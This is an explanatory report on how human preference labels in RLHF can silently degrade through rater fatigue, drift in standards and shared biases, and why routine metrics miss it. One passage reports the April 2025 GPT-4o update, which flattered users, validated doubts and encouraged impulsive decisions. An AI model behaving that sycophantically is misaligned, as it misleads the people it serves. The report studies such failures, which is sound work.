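# Detecting silent degradation of human feedback during AI model training

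## How human judgments enter training and how they can fail unnoticed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers use it to train for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear, advice is sensible or a refusal was warranted. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people would choose. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games on people's choices between short video clips.

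Raters, the people paid or asked to judge model outputs, still help build the strongest models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical document that accompanies the release, mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". Outsiders do not know what share of the leading laboratories' preference data comes from people rather than other models.

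Human judgments can get worse during training. A rater may get tired, become lenient, or start pasting the questions into a chatbot, while the labels still arrive in the right format and the usual charts look normal. In this report, silent degradation means a loss of label quality that a training run's routine metrics do not show. It can happen because most of those metrics depend on the same people's judgments.

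### One preference pair, start to finish

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one of which a rater marks as better. For example, the policy, which is the model in training, might sample two answers to the prompt "Does boiling tap water remove lead?" Answer A explains in two sentences that boiling drives off water but leaves the lead behind, and recommends a filter certified for lead. Answer B wrongly recommends a ten-minute boil, in four confident paragraphs with headings.

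The rater reads the developer's instructions and picks the better answer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes five-point and eight-point scales on which raters can say how much better one answer is. Developers usually reduce the rating to a single bit, chosen or rejected, before training. This step discards the reasons for the choice, so a guess on a chemistry question looks the same as a choice based on knowledge of chemistry.

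The reward model then learns from many such labels to score any answer. For the InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The rankings covered 33,000 prompts. The policy then trained on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. It wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the policy toward higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. A limited number of human rankings therefore influences many answers that no person reads.

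The updated policy then writes new answers, and some of them go to raters. In the 2017 experiments, these steps ran simultaneously. The policy acted while contractors spent three to five seconds on each comparison of clips, and the reward model was refitted to all the comparisons collected so far. Developers of language models tend to work in rounds. Ouyang and colleagues note that the cycle can repeat with comparisons on the current best policy, though most of their comparisons came from earlier models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly batches, and mentions 14 stages of collection for Meta's Llama 2. In rounds like these, one week's bad labels can affect the model that writes the next week's answers.

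The feedback channel is the whole path from the material on the rater's screen to the label used in training. Any part of it can fail, including parts unrelated to the rater's competence.

### The formula and what it takes for granted

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

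The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B for prompt x. The score is r, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, and a score gap of 1.39 gives 0.80. The gap equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(p/(1−p)), so if raters choose the correct lead answer 80% of the time, the reward model should score it 1.39 higher than the other answer. Training minimises the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs, which grows when the model scores the rejected answer higher. This average depends only on the gaps, so adding five points to every score doesn't change it.

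The function r in this formula has no index for the rater or the date, so it is the same for every rater on every date. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calls this the stable target assumption. Under this assumption, each label is a noisy draw from one fixed probability, and the noise averages out with enough draws.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways in which people don't fit this description. A rater's preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Raters can also have differing tastes, and a developer cannot sort them into types from pairwise choices alone. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the same subject, Lambert adds that preferences "drift during and after labeling".

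Some versions of the formula allow for mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people slip up at some constant rate even when one option is far better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they did not explain the choice of 10%, and fits the rate to data instead. Both approaches assume a constant rate, so they also fail to describe a rater whose error rate climbs from 5% to 20% over a month.

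In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) replace r(x,A) with r(x,A,t), a score that may change over time. They observe that methods without the time index treat a change in preferences as label noise, and their remedy is to give recent labels more weight. This is appropriate if the public has changed its mind and the old labels are stale, but it does harm if the raters have got worse, because the recent labels are then the bad ones. Developers cannot tell from the labels alone which of these has happened.

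### What counts as degradation

A usable definition therefore needs a standard to compare the channel against, as well as a change over time. Let q be the probability that the channel records A as the winner of a given pair on a given date. Let q* be the same probability under the intended judgment, which is the one careful raters would make if they followed the instructions and had enough time. The channel has degraded between two dates if, for the same pair, q has moved away from q*. For example, if q* for the lead question is 0.80, a channel whose q fell from 0.79 in January to 0.66 in June has degraded.

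Holding the pair fixed excludes changes in the mix of prompts from the definition. Measuring against the intended judgment excludes deliberate rewrites of the instructions, which change q* itself, and ordinary disagreement, which is common. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, reread a subset of Anthropic's public preference dataset to learn why people disagreed about it. Among the items with low agreement, they attributed 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions and only 2% to plain mistakes. This was a qualitative reading of one dataset, and the shares may differ elsewhere.

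The same reading turned up pairs in which both answers were harmful or false. The original form had no option for "both are bad", so raters had to pick one more or less arbitrarily. This made the feedback poor from the start, but it is not degradation unless the quality falls further over time.

The change can have five causes. Fatigue from long hours, heavy workloads or strain makes raters temporarily less careful or accurate. Drift in standards is a lasting change in the criterion a rater applies, so an answer that passed in March fails in June. Some raters hand the question to an AI system and submit its choice as their own. Contamination occurs when model-generated text or labels enter data that the developer treats as human judgment. Finally, the policy's answers can become too long, technical or polished for the raters to judge well.

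Harder answers stretch the definition of degradation a little, because raters have not become worse at judging any particular pair. They are now given pairs that they could never label reliably, which affects the reward model in much the same way.

### Random error and shared bias

How much a given amount of error matters depends heavily on whether it is random or systematic. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) draws the standard distinction between random error, which is unsystematic variation from ambiguous texts or inconsistent judgment, and systematic error, which departs consistently and predictably from the intended meaning. When many raters make a systematic error in the same direction, they share a bias.

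Random error first. On the lead question raters should choose the correct answer 80% of the time. If one label in ten flips at random, the observed rate is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74, and the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 1.05. The reward model sees a gap about a quarter smaller than it should, but the correct answer still wins. This holds generally: random flips at any rate below one half pull a preference toward a coin toss without pushing it across. (The 10% of random answers in the 2017 paper is a milder assumption. Half of those answers land on the intended side by luck, so they do the work of a 5% flip rate.)

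Suppose instead that one label in ten comes from a habit of choosing the longer answer, whatever it contains. The table compares the two kinds of error on three pairs, with log-odds in brackets.

| Pair | Intended preference for the shorter answer | With 10% random flips | With 10% "always the longer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer clearly better | 0.80 (1.39) | 0.74 (1.05) | 0.72 (0.94) |
| Nearly even | 0.52 (0.08) | 0.516 (0.06) | 0.468 (−0.13) |
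| Longer answer clearly better | 0.20 (−1.39) | 0.26 (−1.05) | 0.18 (−1.52) |

On the lead question alone, random flips (0.74) and the length habit (0.72) are hard to tell apart, but comparing several pairs makes the difference clear. Random flips move the rate in every row toward 0.5. The length habit moves every rate toward the longer answer, and it has already reversed the nearly even pair. If the habit governs 40% of the labels, it also reverses the lead question, because the correct answer's share falls to 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. A reward model that fits those labels will rank the advice to boil above the correct answer.

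More data does not correct this. The standard error is about five percentage points with a hundred labels and half a point with ten thousand, but both estimates still center on 0.48, which is the wrong number.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the general case. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters whose preference has shifted by δ, the aggregate shifts by f × δ, however many labels there are. In their example, the aggregate moves from 0.50 to 0.53, which adds about 0.12 to the gap between the two answers' scores. Training can amplify this small change. Under an idealised optimum, the relative odds that the policy writes one answer instead of the other change by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the factor is 3.3.

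Their paper also distinguishes bias from correlation. Raters who share a vendor, a region and a schedule may err together. Such correlation reduces the information in the sample without enlarging the average shift. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative, and the actual correlation among RLHF raters is unmeasured. The paper's hypothesis concerns raters under psychological strain, but the algebra applies to any habit that raters share.

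Lambert names such habits as favoring long answers, judging answers by their opening words, and sycophancy, which is a preference for answers that flatter or agree with the user. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) found in simulations that systematic rater bias hurt a learned scoring system more than random noise did.

### Why the usual metrics miss it

The simplest way to catch bad labels is to compare them with the right answers. Christiano and colleagues could do something close to this with Atari games, because they could check whether training on human choices raised the game score. Most questions that go to raters have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts human ratings with mathematical datasets, where a label is simply true, and notes that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. An expert could settle the lead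 question but not which of two condolence letters is kinder, and sending every pair to an expert would cost too much.

Developers check a reward model by training it on part of the labeled data and counting how often it predicts the held-out labels. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as agreement with a ground-truth reward. In practice, human labels stand in for that ground truth, and when the held-out labels come from the same channel as the training labels, they have the same faults.

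Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on labels from four, and tested it on the group left out. Accuracy was 69.6% on the new raters, against 72.4% on the raters whose labels the model had learned from. This is decent evidence that the model had learned more than a few raters' quirks. This check cannot detect a habit that all five groups share, and the raters were all contractors who had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions.

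In an extreme case, every rater always picks the longer answer. The raters then agree 100% of the time, and correcting for chance agreement does not expose the problem, because their agreement is not due to chance. The reward model learns to measure length, and its held-out accuracy rises to 100%. Agreement and accuracy are both at their maximum, even though the labels contain no judgment of quality.

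Random errors do lower held-out accuracy. On pairs like the lead question, random flips reduce the best possible accuracy from 80% to 74%. But accuracy also drops as the policy improves, because its two answers get closer in quality and the choice between them gets harder to predict. An engineer who sees accuracy fall by a few points could easily attribute the drop to the improving policy.

Raters often do the final evaluation as well. InstructGPT's main metric was how often raters preferred its answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. The prompts were new, but the raters were the same kind of people who had judged the training data, and some were the same individuals. Ouyang and colleagues also ran public benchmarks for truthfulness and toxicity, which provide a check independent of this rater feedback, but only on what they cover. Lambert calls reward-model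 accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" and says that the link from data to behaviour in commercial models remains largely unaudited.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a feedback problem that the company's metrics missed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, with several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This case differs from a gradual decline in a pool of raters because the company had added a new source of feedback with its own bias. But the checks failed in the way described above. Offline evaluations looked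 good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the model. No test before launch specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the evaluation and live test results were good. It began rolling the update back three days later.

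## Rater fatigue within a session and over months

Someone who has compared chatbot answers for five hours will probably judge the next pair less carefully than the first. Some researchers build this decline into their methods. When Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019) combined labels in *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, they assumed that a typical rater's attention rises over the first tasks and then falls. Studies that tracked raters' accuracy over time differ on how often it falls, partly because they cover different spans, from a single session to nine months of the same work.

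### How tired raters could cut corners

A tired rater can read less of each answer. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs and had raters uncover it with the mouse, which recorded what each person read. Raters disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers. They reread text in 54% of trials, and raters who reread answers tended to agree more with one another. Each person judged only ten pairs, so these results describe fresh raters. If tired raters skip even more, their errors will systematically favor answers that open well and go wrong in the last paragraph.

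A rater can also stop choosing and repeat the same label. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues found that students labeling Setswana tweets did this more over time. In preference work, the harm is limited if the software shuffles which answer appears on the left, because a rater who always presses "left" then produces random labels, which add only random error.

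Tired raters may judge responses by length, headings or a confident tone, which saves as much effort as answering at random but does more damage. Many of them may take the same shortcut, and averaging their ratings doesn't remove an error they share. The harm therefore depends on how raters judge responses when they are tired, as well as on how many are tired.

### Nine million labels with little decline

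Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found very little fatigue, though they had expected to find it. They analysed about nine million labels from people who worked on an image dataset for three to nine months through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some raters described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about an image, and others checked those questions and answers. The analysis covers raters who completed at least 100 tasks of one kind, which took five to seven hours. The busiest 1% of those who described images each worked an estimated 45 eight-hour days.

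| Task | Raters with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

A description or question counted as accurate if most of the raters who checked it accepted it, and a check counted as accurate if it matched the majority. This standard could hide a decline that everyone shared, so Hata and colleagues tested it. They judged 1,000 items themselves and matched the majority on 98.2%. They also sent 15,000 items to new raters six months later, whose majority decisions matched the old ones 99.3% of the time. A shared decline is therefore unlikely to explain the flat averages.

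Raters did speed up, however, from 4.5 seconds per check to under 3.4, and their writing became more repetitive. The share of two-word sequences that were unique fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in the descriptions, and from 60.7% to 54.0% in the questions and answers. About 7% of describers and 2% of question writers ended up writing sentences so generic that they fitted almost any image. Those sentences were still correct, so measuring accuracy did not reveal that these people were putting in less effort.

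Hata and colleagues tested whether raters' accuracy stays steady only because they do the minimum they need to get paid. They hired 1,134 raters to check image descriptions such as "the zebras have stripes". Each task had 58 checks, including three test questions with known answers, and a rater's score was the share correct among the last 30 test questions. Roughly half the raters risked rejection if their score fell below 96%, and the rest if it fell below 70%. Within each group, about half could see their score. If raters were aiming for the minimum, those with the lower threshold should have been noticeably less accurate. But the four groups averaged between 93.3% and 95.2%, and neither the threshold nor seeing the score had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

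The threshold did affect who stayed. Of the 267 raters who faced the 96% threshold and could see their score, 200 quit once their score fell below it. With a visible 70% threshold, almost everyone continued.

Hata and colleagues then asked how early they could identify a good rater. Among question writers with at least 200 tasks, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of tasks with a typical error of 3.4 percentage points. Guessing the pool's average for every writer gave an error of 6.9 points. They concluded that a project can identify its good raters early and then use fewer test questions. This saves money if raters are as stable on the project's own task, but if their accuracy declines, the project has removed the test questions that would have revealed it.

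### Raters who did get worse

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) design systems that route work away from tired experts. For *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, they searched for people whose accuracy changed in CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which 2,571 people each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Eighteen people lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between their first 100 photographs and last 100. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, which required at least 75% on ten test questions mixed into the session.

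The individual records are more informative than the count. One rater who passed nine of the ten checks fell to about 15% accuracy around photographs 100 to 120, then recovered completely. With ten checks spread over 200 photographs, a lapse of that length would include only about one check, so it isn't surprising that this person passed. Another rater stayed near perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. A rater who failed the checks was almost perfect for 120 photographs before their accuracy collapsed. Other people stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder images don't explain the drops.

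Eighteen raters are 0.7% of the pool, and some of those drops could be luck. A rater who holds steady at 95%, about the pool's average, would lose more than 10 points between the two halves by chance about once in 2,000 sessions. That gives one or two cases in a pool this size, and steady raters with lower accuracy would add more. A count of raters who *gained* more than 10 points would help show how many of the drops were luck. Luck doesn't explain why an otherwise reliable rater would score 15% on 20 photographs, but fatigue may not explain it either. A phone call would produce the same pattern, and a full recovery within the session looks more like distraction than tiredness.

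*A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger swings. Its six million labels came from 2,413 raters over about six months on a commercial platform run by the Chinese company NetEase. Each question offered three options, for example three pictures of gestures from which the rater picked the odd one out. The platform released the questions in sets that raters finished within a short time, such as a day. Wang and colleagues compared each rater's accuracy on each set with the same rater's overall accuracy, and in some sets the gap exceeded 50 percentage points. For two raters with more than 50,000 labels each, accuracy on neighbouring sets was moderately correlated, so good and bad sets tended to cluster.

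Fatigue is not the only possible explanation for this. The sets called for different skills, and a rater can be good at comparing faces but poor at comparing gestures. Neighbouring sets may also have been of the same kind, which would produce the clusters. The data do undermine the idea that each rater has one fixed ability. Most of the 11 methods that Wang and colleagues tried for combining labels recovered the right answers more often when applied to each set separately.

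### Why the results differ

Hata's finding that average accuracy stayed flat is compatible with Mou's finding that some raters got worse. If each of the 18 CIFAR-10H raters had lost 20 points, the average of the whole pool would have dropped by 0.14 points, far less than the 1.3-point drop among Hata's describers. Hata's figures are also consistent with some describers getting much worse. A typical describer's accuracy changed by 3.3 points up or down, with a standard deviation of 5.6, so some changed by much more.

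The effect of a few bad raters depends on how many of the labels they supply. Everyone in CIFAR-10H labeled the same number of photographs, whereas a fifth of Hata's raters did about 90% of the work. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with about 40 contractors. Each would supply about 2.5% of the labels if they shared the work equally, and the busiest would supply more if they didn't.

Hata and colleagues followed raters from their first task to their last, across many sittings. Raters were sometimes rested and sometimes tired at both ends of that period, so a drop in accuracy late in every sitting could cancel out when the two ends are compared. The data are good evidence that accuracy doesn't decline over weeks or months of simple tasks, but much weaker evidence about the fifth hour of a single day. The CIFAR-10H sessions, at 200 photographs each, don't cover that either.

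Hata's analysis of accuracy over time leaves out raters who quit early. Only 177 of the 3,913 raters who checked questions and answers did enough tasks to be included. The experiment with thresholds shows one way weaker raters drop out, and raters whose work was slipping may have dropped out the same way. In the CIFAR-10H comparison, everyone completed all 200 photographs, so periods of poor work stayed in the data.

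Raters' freedom to stop might explain the contrast. Hata and colleagues suggest that their raters took a break or left whenever they felt tired, and the describers and question writers had two and a half hours for a task that took about four minutes. Task simplicity can't explain it, because sorting photographs is about as simple as checking whether zebras have stripes.

### Long and difficult comparisons

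In preference work, as elsewhere, an average can obscure changes in individual raters. The conditions that may have kept Hata's averages flat are also less likely to hold in this work. Raters in the threshold experiment quit because they could see their scores falling, and those scores came from questions with known answers. Most preference pairs have no known answer, so a rater whose judgment is slipping may get no sign that they should quit.

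In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories. The median comparison took 5.2 minutes, and at that pace 60 pairs take more than five hours. To look for fatigue, the researchers plotted the time each person spent on each pair, in the order the pairs were judged. They kept one very fast rater's data partly because that rater's pace stayed steady. A steady pace is some evidence that a rater didn't rush towards the end, but it doesn't show that the later judgments were as good as the earlier ones.

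Few studies measure quality directly. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality declined over long sessions of side-by-side preference labeling, but it had only five raters for each labeling method, so it is weak evidence for a general effect.

Medicine has better data on difficult judgments. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They also cite a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. As the workday went on, the trainees' drafts generally differed more from the final versions reviewed by senior staff. The gap narrowed temporarily around midday, but less so towards the end of the week. Both studies found declines in the average, whereas CIFAR-10H showed them in only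 a handful of cases. Time of day is an imperfect proxy for tiredness, as is similarity between reports for diagnostic accuracy. Still, reading a scan is more like checking a long technical answer than labelling a CIFAR-10H image is.

### Time pressure and workload

Hata's raters could stop whenever they liked, but people who rate answers for AI companies describe tighter constraints. For *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) interviewed six contract workers who said that their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex over the previous year. Documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing answers on subjects that included medication doses. One worker said that an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this, and said that the ratings did not directly affect its models' output.

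The pressure on raters seems to have continued. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces the newspaper's interview with a rater who worked on Google's Gemini models through the contractor GlobalLogic. About six months into the job, the time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes, the rater had to read, fact-check and rate answers of roughly 500 words each.

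The broadest figures come from the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a union group and the advocacy organisation TechEquity. More than half of those who received time estimates said they were often too short to do the work accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey covers data work in general, not just preference rating, and the union has an interest in the results.

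The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week, so long official hours are not the main complaint. But two thirds spent at least another three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) adds that the people who train AI include full-time employees doing it as an off-hours side job. Such a rater can be tired before the first pair appears, and comparing the start of the session with the end would miss that fatigue.

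Money also makes it harder to stop. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article about people who train AI, follows a worker it calls Katya. Her first project for the data company Mercor was paused after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. When Mercor next offered her work evaluating chatbot conversations, she started on a Sunday evening and kept going until she had to sleep. Employees can face similar pressure. The Nation (2025) describes a GlobalLogic worker who graded and rewrote AI answers and had no paid time off for a year, at a firm that laid off hundreds of people in early 2025. In *This is Capitalism*, Luciana describes monotony and impossible productivity targets among outsourced data workers in Spain serving Apple.

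These accounts show that a developer shouldn't assume its raters rest when they need to. None of them measured accuracy, so they cannot show that the labels got worse.

### Could strain push many raters the same way?

If tired raters only guess more often, the preference signal gets weaker but keeps its direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a more damaging effect, in which raters under sustained psychological strain may come to favour answers that comfort immediately, validate without conditions and put off practical advice. This could happen because people partly use their own feelings as evidence when they judge. Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and the same distressing material could shift together.

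Psychological strain in preference raters might come from rating responses to prompts about self-harm or abuse, or it might carry over from content moderation if the same people do both jobs. Most public evidence of such strain comes from moderation and safety labeling, and outsiders don't know how many preference raters also do that work.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this effect as a hypothesis, with a plan for auditing it, and state that nobody has measured it yet. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires individual rating histories, which AI companies and their vendors keep private. Someone with access to those histories could also look for drift within sessions, and for raters whose labels shift at the same time when the volume of sensitive prompts jumps. The hypothesis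 would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after controlling for prompt topic, model version and changes in the instructions.

Outsiders can only examine what models write. The audit plan collects at least five answers to each of 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information and borderline safety cases. If strained raters shaped the model, the comforting style should appear mainly on the distressing prompts, whereas general training for warmth should increase it on all prompts. But a company might deliberately train its model to be more comforting when a user is in distress, which would produce the same pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list this possibility among the alternative explanations and accept that the pattern alone cannot establish the cause.

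Their proposed pilot would provide even less direct evidence about human raters. It compares three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. GPT-4o, not people, rated the comparisons newly generated for that model's preference training. The pilot can therefore test whether the measures of comforting style are reliable, and whether that style increases after training on another model's preferences, but it cannot show how raters under strain affect a dataset. To study that, they suggest controlled experiments comparing ratings under neutral and stressful conditions. These would need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

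## Drift in the standards raters apply

A well-rested rater who reads every word can still judge the lead question differently in June than in March. Perhaps in March the rater chose the short answer because it was correct. Since then, the rater has come to expect every health answer to explain its reasoning, and now marks the short one down for giving none. This is drift in standards rather than fatigue. A tired rater should improve after a break, but a rater with a new criterion will keep applying it. Reading times and attention checks can look normal throughout.

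Researchers in educational testing have studied drift in raters' standards the longest, because an essay should get the same mark on the first day of scoring as on the last.

### Severity, accuracy and use of the scale

*Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three types of drift. A rater can become more or less severe, which lowers or raises all their scores. Their scores can become more or less accurate, following the quality of the work more or less closely. They can also start using the scale's categories differently, for example by avoiding the extremes.

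The table gives an invented example of each, in which a rater scores four chatbot answers from 1 to 7. The March scores match an expert panel's.

| Answer | March | June, more severe | June, less accurate | June, avoiding extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| X | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Z | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 4.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

A developer who watches only the average score will notice the change in severity and miss the other two.

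With pairwise choices, the effects are nearly the opposite. The four answers form six pairs. The more severe rater still ranks every pair as before, because taking a point off both answers leaves the gap between them unchanged. The less accurate rater now gets two of the six pairs wrong, preferring W to X and Y to Z. The rater who avoids extremes doesn't reverse any pairs. This rater now gives Y and Z the same score, but may still see that Z is better when forced to choose. Avoiding extremes matters more when raters also record how much better an answer is, because the rater then records "slightly better" instead of "much better".

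A change in a rater's severity doesn't always cancel out when responses are compared. If a developer builds pairs from separate scores, a response that got a 4 in March looks equal to a better one that got a 4 in June, after the rater had become stricter. A rater can also become stricter about only one quality. If they start to penalise missing explanations, a short answer they used to prefer loses points and a long one that includes an explanation doesn't, which can reverse their choice.

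Raters can differ a lot on some criteria and very little on others. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, compared two reviewers who scored recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent. One was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than the other about delays in the agent's replies, but only 0.13 stricter about the structure of the conversation. The reviewers differed most on judgments of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether the video froze. This is relevant to preference labels because they consist largely of judgments of degree.

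### A model with a severity term for each date

To separate a harsh rater from a weak essay, testing researchers use the many-facet Rasch model. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, sets out several versions that allow for time. One of them is equivalent to this formula for the odds that a rater gives score k rather than the score just below it:

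$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = D\,(\theta_j - \beta_i - \beta_{rt} - d_k)$$

- θ<sub>j</sub> is the ability of examinee j. For chatbot answers, it would be the quality of answer j.
- β<sub>i</sub> is the difficulty of task i.
- β<sub>rt</sub> is the severity of rater r in period t, which might be an hour, a session or a day.
- d<sub>k</sub> is the difficulty of the step from score k−1 to score k.
- D is a constant, 1.7, that brings the logistic curve close to the normal curve.

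If a rater is equally likely to give a 4 or a 5 and their severity then rises by 0.5, the log-odds of a 5 over a 4 fall by 0.85. When the rater gives one of those two scores, the chance that it is a 5 drops from 50% to 30%.

A simpler version gives each rater one severity and adds one term per period that all raters share. It measures how the pool's average severity changes but cannot show which raters changed. Giving each rater their own steps d<sub>k</sub> captures differences in how raters use the scale. The formula has no term for accuracy, so inaccurate raters can be detected only because their scores scatter more than the model predicts.

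Uto's version assumes that a rater's severity today is probably close to yesterday's, and estimates how much each rater's severity tends to change. The assumption helps most when few raters score the same work. In simulations with two raters per essay, it cut the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28.

Uto tried the model on 134 student essays, which ten raters scored over four days, each in their own random order. Four of the ten drifted noticeably. One became more lenient, with estimated severity falling from 0.44 to about zero in three days, and another's severity moved up and down daily. The other six were stable or nearly so. Uto also asked three extra raters to change their severity on purpose, and the model's estimates matched the instructions. The estimate for the rater told to get stricter each day rose from −1.19 to 0.32.

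Because each rater scored the essays in a different random order, this method could detect a change in standards even if all ten raters shared it. The essays that one rater scored on Monday were spread over the week for the others. Preference raters usually score answers in the week they are produced, and the policy that produces them has changed since the last batch, so a shift in scores could come from the raters or from the policy.

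The model also needs adapting for pairwise choices, where β<sub>rt</sub> cancels. A useful version would need terms for changing tastes, such as a separate weight for each rater and period on the difference in length between the two answers.

### What examinations show

In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) estimated the severity of raters over five successive periods of scoring an essay from the Golden State Examination, a Californian school test. During scoring, the researchers gave feedback on severity to "table leaders", who interpreted it and passed it on to the raters. The raters drifted towards the mean, with harsh raters becoming more lenient and lenient ones harsher. Hoskens and Wilson had also planned to compare the feedback with a control condition, but this comparison failed. They believed that the two conditions had mixed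 at the level of the table leaders. The study is therefore good evidence of drift but provides little evidence of whether feedback prevents it.

Convergence of this kind raises agreement, and it is an improvement only if the mean was the right standard.

Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, used a many-facet Rasch approach to analyse scoring of the 2002 Advanced Placement examination in English literature, which American high-school students take for college credit. They found that some raters' accuracy changed significantly as scoring went on, while others changed how they used the scale. Neither change necessarily affects a rater's average score. Each essay in this examination normally gets only one rating, so there is no second rating to compare it with. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) therefore had experienced readers agree on scores for a set of benchmark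 essays, and gave copies of those essays to the raters during live scoring.

Rater drift can have a tiny effect on students' scores. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019) studied a multi-state school assessment over three annual rounds, from 2016 to 2018, and measured raters' severity against responses that experts had already scored. According to a summary by their employer, Measurement Incorporated, mathematics scoring was relatively stable, and raters became slightly harsher on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed students' scores by less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

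Drift in preference labels may do more harm than drift in exam scores. A student's result combines several items, so opposite drifts partly cancel, as they did here. Exam programmes also monitor their raters closely. In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), Palermo describes the 2017 scoring of an English assessment taken by 1.7 million students. One response in twenty was a hidden benchmark, and two raters independently scored 15% of responses. Across 1,329 raters and 644,670 benchmark scores, he found no collective change in accuracy over time, though individuals varied considerably from day to day. These raters were supervised and used a rubric and a three-point scale, so the finding may not apply to a pool that compares open-ended answers without benchmarks.

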